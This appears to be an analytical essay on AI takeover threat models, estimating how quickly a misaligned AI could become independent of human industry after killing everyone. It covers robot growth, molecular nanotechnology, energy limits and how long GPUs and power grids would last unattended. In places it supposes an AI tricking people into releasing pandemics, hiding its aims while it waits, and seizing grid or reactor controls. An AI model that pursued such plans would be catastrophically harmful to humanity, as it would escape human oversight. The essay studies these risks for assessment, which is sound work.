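Suppose that the number of robots takes a year to double at first, and that the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months and the three after that take nine months. Ten doublings take about five and a half years, instead of the ten years they would take at a constant growth rate. If the growth rate doubled only after every five doublings, ten doublings would take seven and a half years. If the first doubling took two years, all these times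 would be twice as long. The pattern can't continue forever, since in the first example the number of robots would become infinite after six years.

The figures in the table are not strictly comparable, because some are based on the number of units an industry has produced, while those for the whole economy, agriculture and computer chips are based on research spending. Davidson and Hadshar assume that research on robots would double whenever the number of robots did. They think this is roughly reasonable because more robots would provide more data and more chances to experiment.

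Some of Davidson and Hadshar's readers thought a superintelligent AI would learn more from each robot it built, so costs would fall faster than they have in human-run industries. But Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the costs of factories, machines and infrastructure may fall more slowly than those of robots as more are built, and that whichever improves most slowly could hold back everything else. If robots became eight times cheaper but power stations still took years to build, the extra robots couldn't run until new stations were finished.

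## The view that an AI could do without today's industry

Lee and Cotra both ask when machines could take over the work that people now do in mines, chip factories and power stations. Others think an AI could kill everyone before machines had taken over much of that work, and still survive. It might use the hardware people left behind while it slowly built its own industry, or it might invent tiny self-copying machines and never need chip factories or a power grid.

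### Scavenging after everyone is dead

Byrnes described the scavenging idea in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*, while arguing with a commenter. The commenter accepted, for the sake of argument, that a misaligned superintelligence might appear in a world much like today's and need very few chips, but thought it would still depend on people for some time, because developing any technology that removed the need for supply chains would take at least a year of real-world experiments.

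Byrnes replied that the AI could get rid of people before it had such a technology, for instance by hiring some of them to release pandemics or tricking them into it. He argued that if the power grid then failed, the AI could rebuild with only one chip connected to a solar panel and one robot that could build more robots and collect more chips and panels. The commenter answered that this equipment also depended on industry and would stop working within weeks or months. The commenter argued that with so little computing power and few easily accessible resources, AIs would need at least 300 to 3,000 years before they could keep producing robots.

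To find out where they disagreed, Byrnes simplified the story. In his version, everyone dies at the same moment. One AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, is running on a chip attached to a solar panel and remotely steering two robots. It can run another copy of itself each time the robots bring back another chip and panel, and it has another robot to steer each time they build one from scrap.

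Byrnes asks what would break within weeks or months. Solar cells can work for 30 years, and he has seen reports of graphics chips lasting for decades. While the AI could not replace its chips, it would keep them clean and cool. It could find decent ones in houses on every street and, he thinks, hundreds of millions more in data centres. If one robot broke, another could repair it. He thinks crude robots would be good enough, and mentions a machine without fingers that students built for $20,000. It can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal when a person steers it.

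The commenter replied that the grid would collapse within days and that the AI would have no power after two weeks at most. The commenter's evidence was two Reddit threads, one from a forum about surviving zombies. Byrnes pointed out that he had put a solar panel in the story so that the AI would not need the grid. He admitted that running a chip from a panel takes some work, since the home solar systems where he lives shut down when the grid does. But he thought a resourceful electrical engineer could solve this with car batteries, wires and the electronics already attached to the panels.

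The commenter had not realised that the AI was off the grid, and agreed that such an AI could rebuild supply chains from scratch, though painfully and slowly. Byrnes had already accepted that the AI copies would need a long time before they could run a semiconductor supply chain, but he thought they would have "all the time in the world".

Scavenging would let the AI run longer on existing hardware, but it would not speed up rebuilding the industry needed to make more. If its solar panels last 30 years, the AI survives if rebuilding takes 20 years, but if rebuilding takes 300, it runs out of working hardware long before it can make replacements. Neither Byrnes nor the commenter explained how to estimate the rebuild time, so their agreement that the AI would eventually succeed rests mostly on intuition.

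Byrnes gives one reason to expect a shorter rebuild. Companies have designed the chip industry to make chips cheaply, but an AI without competitors could choose methods that are easier to set up. The most advanced factories print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, using very complicated machines. An electron beam can draw finer patterns, and Byrnes says the equipment is vastly easier to build. This method is very slow, so he imagines square-kilometre warehouses holding millions of these machines. It would simplify one step of chipmaking, but the AI would still have to purify silicon, grow crystals, and etch and wire the chips, and its robots would have to build all those machines.

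### What a scavenging AI would have to be able to do

The AI would have to think as well as a very capable person while running on one or a few chips. Byrnes expects future AI to become that efficient. But the commenter expects the first AI systems that transform the world to need far more computing power, and thinks that people will already have either made AI safe or lost control of it by the time a superintelligence can run on personal computers.

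Electricity is an easier problem. Suppose that a chip and its cooling draw 500 watts continuously, and that each square metre of solar panel averages 40 watts over 24 hours. The chip then needs 12.5 square metres of panels, plus batteries for the night. Each copy of the AI would need roughly a house roof of panels, which scavenging robots could probably find.

The robots are a harder requirement, because stripping motors and bearings from old machines and turning them into a working robot takes a lot of skill. Byrnes replies that good engineers can already make impressive mechanical hands from ordinary parts. But he doesn't say how quickly his robots could build others, which determines how fast their number would grow. If each robot takes a year to build another one, two robots become about 2,000 in ten years. If it takes three years, they become about 20. Lee's worry about repair also matters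 most here, because two robots that break down at the same time cannot fix each other. Byrnes says that in reality the AI would probably have many robots and solar-powered chips in different places.

The AI would also have to learn chipmaking without experienced workers, but it would have time for many failed attempts as long as the scavenged chips kept working.

If an AI with these abilities existed, it could kill everyone while people still did nearly all the work in industry. It would already be self-sufficient by Cotra's definition, since the AI systems left behind could keep multiplying after everyone died, even though they would start with very little. But the scenario shows only that an early attack might succeed. An AI that cared about its future would have a much better chance with 10,000 robots than with two, and would have to weigh this against the risk that people discovered its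 aims while it waited.

### Using human industry until something better exists

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. In an online supplement, *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization before it could be dangerous?*, they guess that an AI could "productively piggyback on human infrastructure" until it had a more advanced way of rearranging matter. It could use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing laboratories to develop its own biotechnology, until it was completely self-sufficient.

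On this view, the AI keeps people alive as long as it needs their industry, so it doesn't have to survive on scavenged parts. Extinction can still come early if the AI develops the new technology quickly. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that enough copies of the AI would soon be available to work on it, because a company can copy a trained model onto all its suitable computers. They estimate that about 200,000 copies of the language model GPT-5 were running at any one time in August 2025.

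They also point out that humans started out naked on the savannah and built a technological civilisation, whereas an AI would start with all of today's industry. This is a good reason to think that an AI could build its own industry, but a weaker reason to think it could do so quickly, because humans took tens of thousands of years.

### What molecular machines would have to do

Yudkowsky and Soares's main example of a better way to rearrange matter is a machine that builds things molecule by molecule. To replace today's industry, such machines would have to collect energy and raw materials, arrange atoms correctly, and correct or tolerate mistakes. They would also have to copy themselves, then stop and build whatever the AI needed, including something to run on.

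Living things already reproduce and make materials without human industry. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe algae as solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide that can double in number in less than a day. Algae contain ribosomes, molecular machines that read genetic instructions and assemble proteins from them. Proteins can help make other materials, such as bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI could use ribosomes to build new molecular tools, then use those tools to build machines from materials stronger than protein.

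They give two reasons to think engineers could do better than nature. Evolution works through small changes that each help the organism, so it rarely produces a device that is useless until it is complete. It also relies on proteins, which mostly hold their shape through forces much weaker than the bonds between the carbon atoms in diamond.

Much of this view comes from the engineer Eric Drexler, whose book *Nanosystems* (1992) explored what machines could do with mechanosynthesis, which means building things by moving atoms or small molecules directly into position. One of Drexler's designs is a gear made of about 3,500 atoms, whereas a ribosome has more than 100,000. Yudkowsky and Soares write that, by Drexler's conservative calculations, tiny factories could double in number every hour. They acknowledge that a design that is possible in principle could still be too difficult for the first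 AI systems smarter than humans. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could manage it, but they say their book's argument doesn't depend on that.

An AI with a working molecular factory might still depend on today's industry. *What is a Nanofactory?*, by the Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that tried to develop one, describes a desktop-sized machine that would take in simple hydrocarbons such as natural gas or propane and would need electricity and cooling. Somebody would still have to run the gas wells and the power supply until the factory could build replacements for them. Yudkowsky's self-copying machines would avoid this by running on sunlight and air, but that makes them considerably harder to design.

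### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought that machines like Drexler's were physically impossible. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes him as writing in 2001 that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world".

*Drexler Smalley Debate*, published in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003, gives Smalley's two main objections. The "fat fingers" problem is that a machine would have to control several atoms at once in a very small space. Its fingers would also be made of atoms, so there wouldn't be room for enough fingers. The "sticky fingers" problem is that an atom would often bond to the finger carrying it and not come off.

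Drexler replied in an open letter on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation he had co-founded. He said that his proposed machines had no such fingers and didn't need them, because they would bring reactive molecules together as enzymes and ribosomes do, without gripping each atom separately.

Smalley then argued that controlled chemistry of this kind needs water, as it does in living cells, which would greatly limit the materials such machines could build. In a June 2004 letter, Drexler challenged opponents of nanotechnology to discuss the physical details. He wrote that he had heard of scientists who agreed with Smalley's conclusions, but none had been willing to endorse the argument about water.

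Ribosomes show that molecular machines can build complicated things, but they don't show that a machine could build diamond in dry air, which is what Drexler had in mind. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that Smalley's objections are about placing atoms, not about self-replication. Bacteria copy themselves without Drexler's kind of mechanosynthesis.

### What happened in the laboratory

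In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a computational physicist who writes as titotal reports that Yudkowsky seems to have invented the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", but that scientists had worked on a related idea. The Nanofactory Collaboration, led by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, wanted to build diamond-like structures by mechanosynthesis. It planned to assemble complex structures and scale up the process by 2023, and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

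Nearly all their work was theoretical. In one paper, they simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. The pair attached easily to the diamond but also stayed attached to the tool. When the tool pulled away, it took less energy for the carbon to come off with it than to stay behind. In the simulations, a tool with a germanium tip failed four times out of five, and one with a silicon tip failed every time. The tools could also fuse with each other if they touched. A later paper reported that the germanium tool always worked in a more advanced simulation, which titotal found hard to believe.

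Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. He told titotal that they spent ten months on diamond and got only a few blurred images of its surface. When their microscope's tip lost its shape, they had to move it to a metal sample, restore it there and bring it back. They switched to silicon, which was much easier to work with, and flipped a molecular switch with mechanical force.

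Based on this history, titotal guessed that such nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the rate of research in 2023, if they were possible at all. According to the same article, Yudkowsky had guessed in 1999 that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

Researchers have since placed carbon atoms in this way. Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, put pairs of carbon atoms at chosen places on a silicon surface and then bonded further pairs to them. Freitas is a co-author. A month later, researchers at the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026) adding carbon atoms to a silicon surface and removing silicon atoms from it.

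These results make titotal's account out of date on an important point, since it described placing even one pair of carbon atoms as too hard. But they are still far from a machine that copies itself. The researchers built structures from small groups of atoms, using a laboratory microscope and a carefully prepared surface. A replicator would have to place many thousands of atoms without a microscope or a team of physicists.

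### How much an AI could work out without experiments

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected in a comment on titotal's article that human progress may be a poor guide to what a superintelligence could do. He wanted to know whether a million superintelligences could develop nanotechnology within a few years. He thought that if it took them ten years or more, they would probably find better ways to take over.

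Kokotajlo and titotal disagreed strongly about whether a self-copying factory could be made of diamond-like material. Kokotajlo gave an 80 per cent chance that it was possible, while titotal gave between 0 and 10 per cent. They were closer on other materials. Kokotajlo was 95 per cent confident that some self-copying factory could be far more capable than ordinary life, and titotal thought it more than 95 per cent likely that something self-copying could outperform bacteria and viruses, though it was unclear by how much. Kokotajlo put the chance that a very powerful nanofactory would appear at about 50 per cent, but admitted that he had more or less made the number up.

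The disagreement that matters most for timing is about experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the basic difficulty with a shopping trip in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*. The trip takes three hours, and two of them go on travelling by horse. A car ten times as fast cuts the travelling to 12 minutes, but the trip still takes an hour and 12 minutes because the shopping takes as long as before. The same applies to research:

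*total time = thinking time ÷ how much faster the AI thinks + waiting time*

Suppose people would need 60 years to develop a molecular factory, including 15 years spent waiting for experiments. An AI that thinks 10,000 times as fast would do the other 45 years of work in less than two days, but it would still have to wait 15 years for the experiments. To finish in a year and a half, it would also have to cut the waiting by a factor of ten.

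Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could spend much less time waiting for test results. It could find answers in existing data, run many tests at once, or combine several tests into one and separate the results afterwards. It could also build equipment that gave results sooner. Sometimes it could skip a test by designing a device that would work whichever of its best guesses was correct.

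One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples is Einstein's theory of general relativity, which he completed in 1915 and astronomers first tested on new data during the solar eclipse of 1919. They say careful thinkers could tell before the eclipse that the theory was right, because it explained a known oddity in Mercury's orbit. Another example is the Human Genome Project, which scientists expected to take 15 years. They did most of the mapping in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. That speed-up supports Yudkowsky and Soares, although the project as a whole finished only two years early.

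An AI may be able to work out less about chemistry from theory than Einstein could about gravity. As titotal explains, the equations that describe how atoms behave are too hard to solve exactly, so scientists rely on approximations, and good simulations can take days or weeks on a supercomputer. Moriarty's team also ran into practical problems that theorists had not foreseen. The team learned how troublesome diamond was by spending ten months on it, though a cleverer researcher might have started with silicon.

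Biologists face a similar problem, because they do not yet have a substitute for the laboratory. More than a hundred scientists are still working on models that could accurately simulate a living organism. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* predicts that AI will speed up biology, but argues that scientists must first make experiments easier and faster, and find better ways to study living things.

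An AI in a hurry would therefore need laboratories, and titotal argues that these would slow it down. Experiments done by people would go at human speed, and people would first have to build any automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo thinks a million superintelligences with an obedient country to help them could build one in a year or two, and that people following their instructions would work faster than scientists do now. Both claims depend on how many people would cooperate, and titotal doubts that they could all keep the secret.

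The laboratory history is good evidence that nanotechnology is difficult for people, but weaker evidence that it would be difficult for a superintelligence, because nobody knows how much of the difficulty better thinking would remove. In the LessWrong discussion of *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal said the article was about one proposed technology and was not meant to disprove AI risk as a whole.

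### How fast self-copying machines could multiply

Once an AI had a working replicator, growth could be very fast. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar use living things to estimate the fastest rate at which a population of machines could double:

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | Why it may be a poor model for industry |
|---|---|---|
| Some bacteria | hours | Too simple to build complex machines |
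| Fruit flies | days | Have brains, but are weak and not very clever |
| Rats | about six weeks | A more cautious comparison |

They conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks. This is an upper limit on the speed of growth with mature technology, which they expect to come after robot factories that double about once a year.

They also check whether robots could start doubling that fast before reaching the limit of what the Earth could support. If humanoid robots used as much power as human bodies, 5 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run about 100 trillion of them, a billion times the number built by 2025. If costs kept falling along past learning curves until there were that many robots, the doubling time would shrink from a year to a few days on their cautious assumption and to a few hours on their middle one. On their most aggressive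 assumption it would be less than a second, an absurd result that shows how little such a long extrapolation can prove.

If inventing the machines takes decades, it makes little difference to the total time whether they then double every hour or every six weeks. Growing from one tonne of machines to a billion tonnes takes 30 doublings, which is 30 hours at the faster rate and about three and a half years at the slower one.

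Replicators outside a laboratory would also have to find all their own materials. Algae and bacteria often stop growing for lack of iron, according to *grey goo is unlikely*, an essay criticising several proposed nanobot designs. A machine made only of elements from the air would avoid this problem, but it could not use any metals. The essay also points out that very small machines can't keep one part much hotter than another, so they could not melt material the way a 3D printer does.

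### The limit set by energy

Binder worked out how fast an energy system could reproduce itself in *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*. He has a PhD in physics and works on biosecurity at Coefficient Giving, according to Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth*. His starting point is the same limit that one of Davidson and Hadshar's readers raised, that a solar panel must first repay the energy it took to make. Binder measures this with the energy payback time:

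*energy payback time = energy needed to build it ÷ energy it produces each day*

A solar panel that takes 100 megajoules to build and produces 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days. If all its energy went into making more panels, the number of panels would double in about seven days. An economy that ran on these panels could not grow any faster than that, even if making everything else took no energy.

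Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. Most of their material helps them survive outdoors for decades, which is unnecessary if the number of panels doubles every few weeks. Binder therefore designed a panel to last one year. It is a thin plastic film, weighing about 100 grams per square metre, that robots would roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. The whole system, including batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it.

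The factories that make the panels take energy to build too. In a slow economy, a factory spreads this energy over many years of production. In a fast-growing one, most factories are new, so each panel has to carry a larger share. If *g* is the growth rate per day, Binder's figures for this system give

*payback time in days = 10.4 + 154g*

The growth rate can't exceed one divided by the payback time, so the fastest possible rate, *g*, satisfies *g* × (10.4 + 154*g*) = 1. That gives about 5.4 per cent a day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays in processing materials and building factories raise the doubling time to 16 days. Binder tried four designs, with delays of up to 12 days at each transport step, and found shortest doubling times between about ten days and a month.

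This result depends on unlimited robot labour and on technology that companies don't yet use at scale. For example, one catalyst in Binder's batteries would have to last a year, but researchers have only shown that it lasts hundreds of hours. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows such rapid growth is possible but offers very little evidence about how likely it is.

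Binder left nanotechnology out of his calculation, but he doesn't think it would escape these limits. Its batteries would depend on the same chemical bonds, and its power lines on the same physics. But he cannot rule out that energy production would double in several days if nanotechnology used all its energy where it was collected.

Yudkowsky and Soares's hourly doubling is much faster than Binder's estimate. They also cite a calculation by Freitas that tiny machines using sunlight and air could multiply enough to black out the sky in less than three days. These figures don't necessarily contradict Binder's, because a very thin layer of tiny machines takes little energy to build, whereas a system that has to supply computers with steady power also needs wiring, storage and weatherproof panels.

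### Why fast copying is not enough to make chips

A bacterium that divides every hour shows that a very small machine can gather materials and copy itself, but not that it can build anything else. Cells work in water at mild temperatures, mostly with common elements. Chipmaking needs extremely pure silicon, furnaces hot enough to destroy any cell, and billions of precisely placed transistors.

New abilities could also make a replicator slower, because it would have more to copy. Asimov Press's *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division* lists genome size and the time needed to make new ribosomes among the limits on how fast cells divide. Similarly, Binder argues that algae can double every couple of hours but can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or carry energy over long distances, so nothing like them could power an economy.

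Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the replicators don't have to make chips directly. Ribosomes could make proteins, the proteins could make better tools, and those tools could eventually make computers. This might work, but each new set of tools would take more time, because it would need its own design and probably its own experiments.

An AI might also manage without silicon chips. Byrnes points out that brains are computing devices that grow from food and oxygen, so it must be possible to grow something similar in vats tended by robots. Another LessWrong commenter imagines engineered insects that multiply on cheap feed until they weigh a billion tonnes and then combine into large robots, which the commenter thinks could take about 100 days. Starting from a few flies, that would take nearly 60 doublings, or one about every 40 hours, which is roughly as fast as real fruit flies can multiply.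 But the estimate leaves out the time the AI would need to design cells that can form robots. An AI that planned to run on brain-like tissue would also have to learn how, and would be wise to try while its chips still worked and people were still there to maintain them.

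## How long AI hardware would run with nobody to maintain it

If an AI killed everyone while people still made its chips, it would have to run on the hardware they left behind. AI Impacts estimates that those chips would last five to seven years, while Byrnes has seen reports of graphics chips lasting for decades. Fault records from data centres suggest that many chips would run for more than seven years, but most of them would probably lose power within days or weeks.

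### Failure, wear-out and obsolescence

Most AI runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), usually eight to a server. A GPU can fail at any age, but failures become more common as years of heat and current wear it out. Owners also replace working GPUs as obsolete when newer ones do the same work much more cheaply. Obsolescence would not force an AI to stop using a GPU, because nobody would be making newer ones.

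Many failures are also temporary. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) distinguishes faults that engineers can clear by restarting a program from those that require them to reset, repair or replace the hardware. Restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7 per cent of failures in 19 large training jobs at ByteDance, and 73 per cent in a separate study of 256 GPUs. The number of failures is therefore a poor measure of how many chips a data centre has permanently lost.

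### Meta's fault counts

A loss rate of about 9 per cent a year comes from Meta's training of the language model Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. It blames 148 of them on faulty GPUs and 72 on the GPUs' memory. Those 220 faults equal 1.3 per cent of the GPUs in 54 days, or about 9 per cent a year. (Meta gives the 148 faults as 30.1 per cent of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35 per cent. The counts add up to 419 and the percentages don't add up to 100, so the count is probably right.)

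The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as a rate of permanent loss, because Meta counted interruptions rather than GPUs that never worked again. Some of the 220 faults may have needed only a reset, and one bad GPU could have caused several of them.

Meta later had fewer GPU faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job on about 32,000 GPUs that had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Faults in GPU memory or computing caused 205 of the 678 interruptions. If each server held eight GPUs, those faults affected the equivalent of about 3.2 per cent of the GPUs a year. Computing faults had been the main cause of interruptions until Meta fixed some of them and began removing faulty GPUs more aggressively. Part of the improvement therefore depended on having replacements.

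Salpekar and colleagues also estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. That is only 80 failures a day, but each one can stop the whole job, because GPUs training a model together normally have to wait for each other. An AI that only needed to keep running could divide its chips into small groups, so that each failure would stop only one group.

### What other fleets show

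Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 504 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, which had 17 failures in 55 days. Ten of these had error codes that identified them as GPU failures, and the recommended response to all ten was to restart a program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators excluded a server from a job. If a few bad machines cause many of the failures, the failure rate should fall once those machines are gone.

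An AI could handle many of these problems through software. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of errors on Delta, a supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. Its GPU servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time. One memory error lasted 17 days because nobody was watching for it and nobody reset the GPU, which an AI could have done itself.

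The closest match to a salvaged fleet is a cluster that Cao, Guo and colleagues built entirely from second-hand parts and described in *DumpsterCluster* (2026). It had 128 V100 GPUs, a model Nvidia released in 2018. Over a year of running it, they recorded 58 incidents and cleared 50 with resets. The other eight involved broken parts: one GPU, two network cards and five CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run each server.

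One of the 128 GPUs failed, a loss of only 0.8 per cent a year. However, the team had stress-tested the GPUs beforehand and rejected the weak ones, and a single failure is too few to give a reliable rate. The CPUs failed much more often. Each of the cluster's 16 servers had room for two, so about five in 32 failed. If nobody had replaced them, up to five servers might have stopped, making up to 40 working GPUs unusable.

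An AI without repair robots could therefore lose the use of most of its GPUs because of faults in cheaper parts. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. Without repairs, 22 to 46 per cent of the hardware would fail within a year at those rates.

The longest detailed record comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran for nearly seven years. In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed how long its 18,688 GPUs lasted. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke reads their survival chart as showing that more than 95 per cent of GPUs in the lowest and coolest of three stacked cages survived three years. After six years, more than 90 per cent survived in the best positions and more than 60 per cent in the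 worst.

These figures are for GPUs that people had repaired. Titan's operators had to rework the GPUs' mechanical assembly twice and their circuit boards once. Without those repairs, the machine might have had a much shorter life.

### The dispute over depreciation

Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* quotes an AI architect at Alphabet, Google's parent company, as saying that a GPU lasts one or two years under normal data-centre use, and three at most. Tom's Hardware could not verify the speaker's identity. Goedecke traced the quote to a screenshot posted by an anonymous investor, and thinks it came from a service that pays industry insiders for interviews.

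Chip owners and sellers report much longer lives. Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full utilisation, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, which Nvidia began making in 2020. *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) quotes Nvidia's finance chief saying that GPUs shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilisation. These companies benefit if investors think GPUs last, and the statements don't include how many other chips failed, but they are still hard to reconcile with a three-year limit.

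Investors care how long GPUs last because a company spreads the cost of each one over the years it expects to use it. A $30,000 GPU reduces annual profit by $15,000 if the company assumes a life of two years, and by $5,000 if it assumes six. The argument over GPU lifespans is mostly about how long a GPU will earn enough to be worth running, so a company could be right to write one off after three years even if it would work for 15.

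The V100 is an extreme example. Cao and colleagues found that its price had fallen from $10,000 to about $60 by March 2026, but their cluster of V100s could still run a 70-billion-parameter language model. The cluster was slow, and its electricity cost per unit of text was about 40 times that of eight B200s. An AI with plenty of chips and little electricity would therefore run the newest ones and keep the rest as spares.

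### How fast a fleet would shrink

If a fleet loses the same share of its chips every year, then

*share left = (1 − annual loss)^years*

At 9 per cent a year, 91 per cent remain after one year and 83 per cent after two. Half remain after about seven years and a tenth after about 24. Other loss rates give very different answers:

| Record behind the loss rate | Loss per year | Half left after | A tenth left after |
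|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, best positions in the coolest cage | 1.7% | 40 years | 130 years |
| Meta, later job | 3.2% | 21 years | 71 years |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 9% | 7 years | 24 years |
| IBM hardware, 2% a month | 22% | 3 years | 9.5 years |
| IBM hardware, 5% a month | 46% | 1 year | 4 years |

The two Meta rates count every GPU fault as permanent, and the IBM rates assume no repairs. AI Impacts's figure of five to seven years is close to the time it would take half the GPUs to fail at the Llama 3 rate. But the time until half fail is a poor measure of when the AI would run out of hardware, because the other half would still work.

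Spare chips would let an AI run much longer. Each time it halves the number of chips it needs, it gains another seven years at the Llama 3 rate. If it needed only one chip in 100, it would in theory have enough for 49 years.

Better software would have the same effect as more spares. If the AI lost 9 per cent of its chips a year, it would have to run about 10 per cent more copies per chip each year to keep the same number running. AI algorithms have recently been improving much faster than that, although human researchers and a growing supply of chips have contributed to the improvement. If the AI could make its software 16 times as efficient before the gains ran out, that would make up for four halvings of the fleet, or 29 years of losses at that rate.

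The AI could also make its chips last longer by running some of them slowly in a cool room and leaving most of the others switched off. *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, by Ostrouchov and colleagues, covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU life and concludes that reliability depends on how well heat escapes. *Modeling Spatially Correlated Failure-time Data Under Two Distance Functions* (2025) reports failure rates above 15 per cent in some parts of Titan's machine room, compared with about 6 per cent overall, and the highest rate in the top cage. In the cage that Goedecke looked at, roughly 2 per cent of GPUs were lost each year in the best position and 8 per cent in the worst.

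A constant failure rate doesn't account for chips failing more often as they wear out. No large fleet of modern GPUs has yet run for 20 years, so the longer times in the table are guesses. The oldest chips in these records are about eight years old, and newer ones may be less robust. Kim and colleagues cite a study in which H100s had uncorrectable memory errors 3.2 times as often as the older A100s, perhaps because H100s have more memory. The constant rate also leaves out events that destroy many chips at once, such as a fire or a flooded building.

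### What keeps the grid running

There are no comparable records of a large power grid running without staff, so any estimate has to rely on how power stations normally work and on past blackouts.

Electricity supply on a grid has to match demand at every moment. Automatic controls on the generators correct small differences within seconds. Over the following minutes and hours, operators in control rooms start and stop power stations, keep lines from overloading and reroute power around faults. Crews repair the lines and cut back trees.

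An AI with access to the control systems could do much of the control-room work, but it would need robots for physical work such as cutting back trees near power lines. The August 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada began with failures in both kinds of work. The governments' joint investigation found that an alarm system had failed in an Ohio control room, so operators did not realise that power lines were failing after touching overgrown trees. About two hours after the alarms stopped, some 50 million people had lost power.

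If workers died or fled, an AI could cut off whole cities to save electricity for its data centres. That might keep part of a grid running for longer, but storms would bring down lines that nobody could repair. Restarting a failed grid is also difficult, because most large power stations need outside electricity to start.

### How long each source of power would last

These times are rough judgements based on normal fuel stocks and maintenance needs:

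| Source | What would probably stop it | Time without people |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | Feed bunkers run empty | About a day |
| Gas | Pipelines lose pressure | Days to weeks |
| Nuclear | A fault or grid failure shuts down the reactor | Hours to weeks |
| Hydro | Debris or a mechanical fault | Weeks to years |
| Diesel backup | Fuel tanks run dry | One to three days at full load |
| Local solar with batteries | Batteries or electronics fail | Years |

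Coal-fired power stations often have weeks of fuel in the yard, but people drive the bulldozers that push it onto the conveyors. Gas-fired power stations keep little fuel on site and depend on wells and pipeline compressors, some of which need electricity. During the Texas cold spell of February 2021, frozen equipment and power cuts reduced gas production, which left some gas-fired stations short of fuel.

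A nuclear reactor can run for 18 to 24 months on one load of fuel, but with nobody to maintain it, it would probably shut down before the fuel ran out. Reactors shut down automatically when something goes wrong, and often when they lose their connection to the grid. US rules require a licensed operator at the controls whenever a reactor is running. An AI might be able to take over the controls, but designers try to make that hard from outside.

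Hydroelectric stations are the best large power source for an unattended AI, because they need no fuel deliveries and companies already run many of them remotely with nobody on site. A data centre next to a dam could have power for months if the station could run separately from the wider grid. Eventually debris would block the water intakes, or a bearing or valve would fail.

Data centres have batteries that supply power for minutes while diesel generators start. An AI could make the diesel last longer by switching off most of its servers. If a data centre had enough fuel for two days at full load and used only 1 per cent of its normal power, the fuel would last 200 days. In practice it would run out sooner, because large generators use fuel less efficiently at low load. Diesel engines also need fresh oil and filters every few hundred hours.

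Solar panels typically lose about half a per cent of their output each year, so a panel would still produce about 86 per cent of its original power after 30 years. The batteries and the inverters that convert the current usually last only 10 to 15 years. Spare batteries also age in storage, and after the last ones failed, the AI could still run in daylight.

### Cooling, networks and storage

A full data centre can overheat within minutes if its cooling stops. The servers then slow down or shut down, so an AI would usually lose running time before it lost chips. In the job that Salpekar and colleagues describe, cooling systems caused only two of the 678 interruptions, but people were maintaining the pumps and filters. Some data centres also use large amounts of water, and town supplies would stop soon after the power failed. Fans could cool a few chips spread through a cool, well-ventilated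 building.

Networks inside data centres are fairly durable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese company Alibaba, where 0.057 per cent of the links between servers and switches failed each month and 0.051 per cent of the switches crashed or had critical errors, which is less than 1 per cent a year in each case. Long-distance links would fail sooner, because they need power along the route and people to repair broken cables. An AI spread over many cities could quickly split into groups that could not communicate with each other.

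Storage drives caused 30 of the interruptions that Salpekar and colleagues reported, and a fault in the drives' built-in software left some of them unable to save new data. The AI could protect itself by keeping copies on different kinds of drives in several places.

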